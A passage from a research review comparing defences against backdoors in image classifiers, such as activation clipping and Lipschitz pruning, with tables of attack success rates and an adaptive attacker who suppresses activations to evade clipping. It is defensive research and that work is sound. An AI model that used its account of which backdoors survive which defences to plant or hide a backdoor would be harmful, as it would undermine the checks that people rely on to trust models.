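MM-BM, which penalises large bounds, mostly failed. MMAC, which penalises large margins, did much better. Its clean accuracy was only about half a point lower, so tighter clipping overall is unlikely to explain the difference. It probably does better because it tightens the bounds that most affect the target class's margin, even where the activations are modest. But the standard deviation of its success rate was 36 points, so clipping worked well on some networks and poorly on others.

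Individual channels look nearly normal on the chessboard-triggered images, but MMDF still caught nearly all of these images because small reductions in many channels can add up to an unusually large loss of margin, as the $2\tau$ argument would suggest.

I-BAU restored the true class for far more images than any of the clipping methods. Li and colleagues' distribution correction restored it for 88% of images in their own networks. Backdoors with weak outliers are therefore hard to remove by clipping, but not especially hard to remove with other methods.

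The number of source classes and the dataset also matter. The next table compares the two better clipping methods on five versions of the chessboard attack.

| Version | Attack success, before | MMAC | MMDF | Triggered inputs, MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine source classes | 99.3% | 26.2% | 0.5% | 52.1% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 99.7% | 58.0% | 4.6% | 30.0% | 63.8% |
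| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 89.6% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 85.7% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.2% | 26.6% | 6.9% | 40.3% | 46.7% |
| German traffic signs | 99.9% | 19.1% | 18.0% | 68.2% | 68.8% |

When the attack used a single source class, it still succeeded more than half the time after MMAC. A trigger for one source class has to outweigh the evidence for only that class, so a weaker signal may be enough.

In the all-to-all version, MMAC removed nearly the whole backdoor. The trigger pattern was the same, so the trigger alone doesn't determine whether caps will work. This fits the idea that all-to-all backdoors need stronger trigger signals, but confirming it would require comparing activations in the two kinds of network. MMDF did worse than MMAC here because some triggered images passed its test.

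On traffic signs, MMDF was hardly better than MMAC. The average attack success rate of 18% comes from five networks and has a standard deviation of 31 points. If the attack succeeded 2% of the time on four networks and 80% on the fifth, the average and spread would be about the same. The defence may therefore have worked almost perfectly on most of the networks and failed on one, and a defender without the trigger couldn't tell whether it had worked on theirs. The defender in this test also had only five clean images per class to set both the bounds and the detection threshold.

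### Retests of Lipschitz pruning

Lipschitz pruning left BadNets with an attack success rate of 1.38% in the original experiments on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues, who built Grond, got 49.02% when they repeated the test with the published code's default settings. They poisoned 5% of the training data in most of their attacks, compared with 10% in the original. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in their retest for *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* and got 33.10%.

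The table gives attack success rates after Lipschitz pruning in all three sets of experiments. The two retests shown here use only ResNet-18s.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, Xu retest | CIFAR-10, Iwahana retest | Traffic signs, Xu retest | Traffic signs, Iwahana retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.38% | 49.02% | 33.10% | 0.47% | 92.98% |
| Blended | 1.90% | 0.54% | 30.46% | 0.00% | 99.41% |
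| WaNet | 0.56% | 2.12% | 100% | 18.14% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 9.88% | 0.74% | 7.39% | 14.63% | 7.85% |
| Clean-label | 2.84% | 0.38% | – | – | – |
| Trojan | 2.06% | – | 1.19% | – | 0.18% |
| Narcissus | – | 97.82% | – | 97.60% | – |
| Adap-Blend | – | 99.62% | – | – | – |

In the CIFAR-10 retest by Xu and colleagues, the method still reduced the success rates of nine of the twelve existing attacks to below 10%, including DFST and the hand-written DFBA backdoor. The exceptions were BadNets, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. Clean accuracy fell by about four points on the BadNets network but by less than half a point on the other two. In the BadNets network, pruning evidently deleted channels that ordinary images needed and still missed part of the backdoor. In the Narcissus and Adap-Blend networks, it deleted little that mattered to either ordinary classification or the backdoor.

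The two 100% results for WaNet are failures of the defence, but they don't show that a usable backdoor survived. Pruning ruined the CIFAR-10 network, reducing its clean accuracy to 10.23%, about what a network would get by assigning every image to the same class. The pruned network assigned every triggered image to the target class. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from 94% to 21%.

Xu and colleagues also tested Lipschitz pruning on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 200 classes.

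| Attack | Attack success, before | After | Clean accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.03% | 64.86% | 80.7% | 70.7% |
| Blended | 95.63% | 23.38% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| WaNet | 99.97% | 99.78% | 81.2% | 77.2% |
| Input-aware | 99.98% | 84.49% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| BppAttack | 92.74% | 2.34% | 81.4% | 80.1% |
| Narcissus | 81.28% | 86.37% | 81.7% | 81.0% |

Tajalli and colleagues measured large changes from both WaNet and BppAttack relative to the size of their triggers, yet pruning removed one backdoor on the ImageNet subset and left the other intact. Evidently, a strong response to a faint trigger doesn't always come from channels with outlier weights.

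### Why the results differ

A badly chosen threshold could explain some of the failures, since the rule can delete only a small share of each layer and the best setting varies between architectures. The defender could have tried a stricter threshold on the Narcissus and Adap-Blend networks, because their clean accuracy had barely fallen. A looser one might have helped with the ruined WaNet networks.

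The threshold less convincingly explains the BadNets result on the ImageNet subset, where pruning lowered clean accuracy by ten points and the attack still worked on 65% of triggered images. A stricter threshold would probably have reduced accuracy further, and a looser one would probably have left more of the backdoor.

*Secure Transfer Learning* tested the threshold in networks that build on someone else's pre-trained feature extractor. The researchers tried every value from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and measured the results with the real trigger. No value gave both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy, because the two fell almost together. This held whether the attacker poisoned the feature extractor, the user's own training data or both. When only the user's data was poisoned, the researchers had to prune the fully connected layers at the end of the network instead of convolutional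 ones.

The same researchers compared each channel's Lipschitz bound with its trigger-activated change in the last four convolutional layers. The two were positively correlated in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with a BadNets backdoor, consistent with Zheng and colleagues' original observation. But they found no consistent relationship in a feature extractor poisoned with the DRUPE attack. In such a network, the Lipschitz bound is the wrong quantity for sorting channels, whatever the threshold.

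The dataset may also explain the poor results that Xu and colleagues found on their ImageNet subset, but the number of classes can't be the only reason. Tiny ImageNet also has 200 classes, and Iwahana and colleagues found an average attack success rate of only 1.84% on it after pruning, although average clean accuracy fell sharply, from 62.2% to 52.6%. The difference could just as easily come from the architecture, since Iwahana and colleagues used a ResNet-18, while Xu and colleagues used an InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional design with larger filters.

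Differences in training seem to affect whether Lipschitz pruning works, even when the dataset and architecture are the same. On traffic signs, it removed BadNets and the blended pattern almost completely in one retest and hardly weakened them in the other. The two teams used different poisoning rates, target classes, learning rates and lengths of training, and their blended patterns may not have been identical. It's unclear which of these differences mattered, but the results show that attacks can't simply be sorted into those that have outliers and those that don't. The same attack, BadNets, can create a backdoor that depends on channels with conspicuous weights in one network and on channels the pruning rule doesn't find in another.

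Narcissus is more likely to lack such channels. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it kept a success rate of at least 86% on all three datasets and both architectures. Its trigger resembles features of the target class, so the network may be able to detect it with filters much like those it already has.

Even so, Xu and colleagues found channels that responded unusually strongly to the trigger in the networks they examined. They used the real triggers to rank channels by trigger-activated change, and pruned those above a threshold. For all ten existing attacks in this test, some threshold gave a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy. This suggests that these networks did have channels worth pruning, and that the main problem was finding them without the trigger.

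This result links the backdoor to channels that the trigger affects strongly. But successful pruning doesn't show that these channels' activations exceeded the clean range.

Lipschitz pruning left the success rate of the Adap-Blend attack at 99.62%, while clipping in *UNIT* reduced it to 15%. The two experiments used different networks, and *UNIT* had clean data, which Lipschitz pruning does not use. Still, the comparison suggests that a backdoor can produce activations high enough to clip without depending on channels with outlier weights, so weights and activations need separate tests.

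### Other defences and misleading success rates

Results for other pruning methods vary just as much. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) compared seven of them, but not Lipschitz pruning or activation clipping, across 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. With 100 clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 16.7% after adversarial neuron pruning and 80.6% after reconstructive neuron pruning, which looks for channels that stay inactive when a damaged network relearns clean images. With two images per class, the median after adversarial neuron pruning rose to 51.4%. The results of adversarial neuron pruning also depended heavily on the attack.

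The best pruning method in that comparison was the team's own, with medians between 4% and 6% whatever the amount of clean data. It creates artificial triggers and looks for channels whose removal stops them from working, rather than for channels with extreme values. Its success suggests that many backdoors depend on a removable set of channels, and that the size of a channel's weights or activations is only one way to find them.

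Early results on vision transformers were mixed. Dunnett and colleagues pruned individual dimensions of the internal representation, since a transformer's main blocks have no convolutional channels. The median attack success rate fell below 7% for BadNets and BppAttack but stayed between 67% and 73% for the input-aware attack. These tests covered one transformer and one traffic-sign dataset, but they give little reason to expect every backdoor in a transformer to sit in a few separate dimensions.

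Whether a method appears to work can also depend on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose. *TARE* (2026) tested nine defences on 14 separately backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. When clean accuracy could drop by at most two points, adversarial neuron pruning deleted too little, and the attack still succeeded on an average of 51% of triggered images. A looser limit would have allowed more pruning, so two papers that set different limits can report opposite results for the same method and both be correct.

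Conversely, a defence can remove the backdoor by damaging the network. *BadBone* (2026) reports that this happened with Lipschitz pruning in visual prompt learning, where a user adapts a pre-trained image model by learning a small addition to its input. Pruning stopped the attack, but the model no longer did the user's task well enough. Together with the Tiny ImageNet results, this suggests that accuracy losses in other settings aren't reliably as small as they were in the original CIFAR-10 experiments.

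A low attack success rate can be misleading even when clean accuracy is high. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested ResNet-18 networks repaired by two other defences, neural attention distillation and BAN, which uses noise in the weights to expose a backdoor. The table gives the success rates of the original trigger and of alternative triggers in the repaired CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | BAN, original trigger | BAN, alternative | Distillation, original trigger | Distillation, alternative |
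|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The high success of the alternative triggers suggests that the repairs had blocked one route to the target class but left others open. However, an optimised pattern can also fool a network without a backdoor, so these figures alone don't show how much of the success was left over from the backdoor. Similarly, clipping or pruning that stops the original patch doesn't necessarily stop every input that could use the same backdoor.

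### An attacker who knows the bounds

Wang and colleagues tested MMAC and MMDF against an attacker who knows how both methods work, has the defender's clean images and controls training. This attacker penalises large activations on triggered images so that clipping will have less to remove. The test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a BadNets patch as the trigger. Without a defence, the backdoor worked every time at all four penalty strengths.

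| Penalty | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, MMAC | Attack success, MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 90.03% | 2.48% | 0.13% |
| Second | 88.68% | 15.76% | 0.30% |
| Third | 82.33% | 39.40% | 5.57% |
| Strongest | 77.77% | 53.08% | 2.28% |

As the penalty grew, more of the backdoor got past MMAC, but the network also became worse at its ordinary task. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in these experiments had a clean accuracy of about 91%, and the strongest penalty more than doubled the error rate. A user who tested the network on clean images would probably notice the drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues take the low accuracy as a sign that the attack has failed, and conclude that their methods are robust.

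The trade-off is good evidence that this attacker could not move this backdoor's activations into the ordinary range without losing accuracy. The other conditions stayed the same as the penalty grew, so the penalty must account for most of the loss. One reason could be that a backdoor with small activations has to share channels and ranges of values with ordinary features, so the two interfere with each other.

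A failed attempt at evasion gives only an upper limit on the loss of clean accuracy that evasion requires, though, because another attacker might get the same result with a smaller loss. Wang and colleagues' chessboard results show that the loss can be much smaller with another trigger. With one source class, the chessboard attack, which required no knowledge of the defence, succeeded 58% of the time after MMAC, slightly more often than BadNets under the strongest penalty. The undefended chessboard networks had a clean accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 77.8% for the penalised BadNets network.

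The experiment used one trigger on one dataset, so it can't establish how much accuracy an attacker must generally give up. The BadNets patch favoured the defender because it relies on large activations more clearly than most triggers do. Spreading the signal might be easier or harder in a network with more channels or on a dataset with different classes. The published results also give no standard deviations, and the success rates under MMDF rise and then fall as the penalty grows, which could be chance variation between training runs.

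The result for MMDF looks stronger, with an attack success rate of at most 5.57%, but the experiment tested MMAC more directly because the penalty targeted the activations that MMAC clips, not the change in margin that MMDF measures. Wang and colleagues also didn't report accuracy on triggered inputs in this test, so MMDF may still have mislabeled many of those images.

### Backdoors without conspicuous weights

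Xu and colleagues reported that a 2025 attack that kept changes to the network's parameters small still succeeded about 87% of the time after Lipschitz pruning on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy above 93%. A backdoor can therefore work without channels whose weights stand out enough for Lipschitz pruning to remove them, and with little loss of accuracy. The study doesn't show whether a backdoor needs unusually large activations, because none of its 17 defences was activation clipping.

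In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can use the weights to tell certain backdoored classifiers from clean reference versions. The reference versions are trained networks with random noise added to their weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that such networks don't arise from ordinary training. They found that their own, related backdoor mostly survived pruning and limits on the size of the weights, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

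The proof concerns what a defender can learn from the weights without the trigger, and it places no limit on how large the activations become once the trigger arrives. Capping activations doesn't require finding the backdoor first, so it could in principle stop a backdoor that nobody can detect. Choudhary and colleagues recommend work on defences of this kind. Eggen and colleagues limited weights rather than activations, so their experiments don't show whether caps would work.
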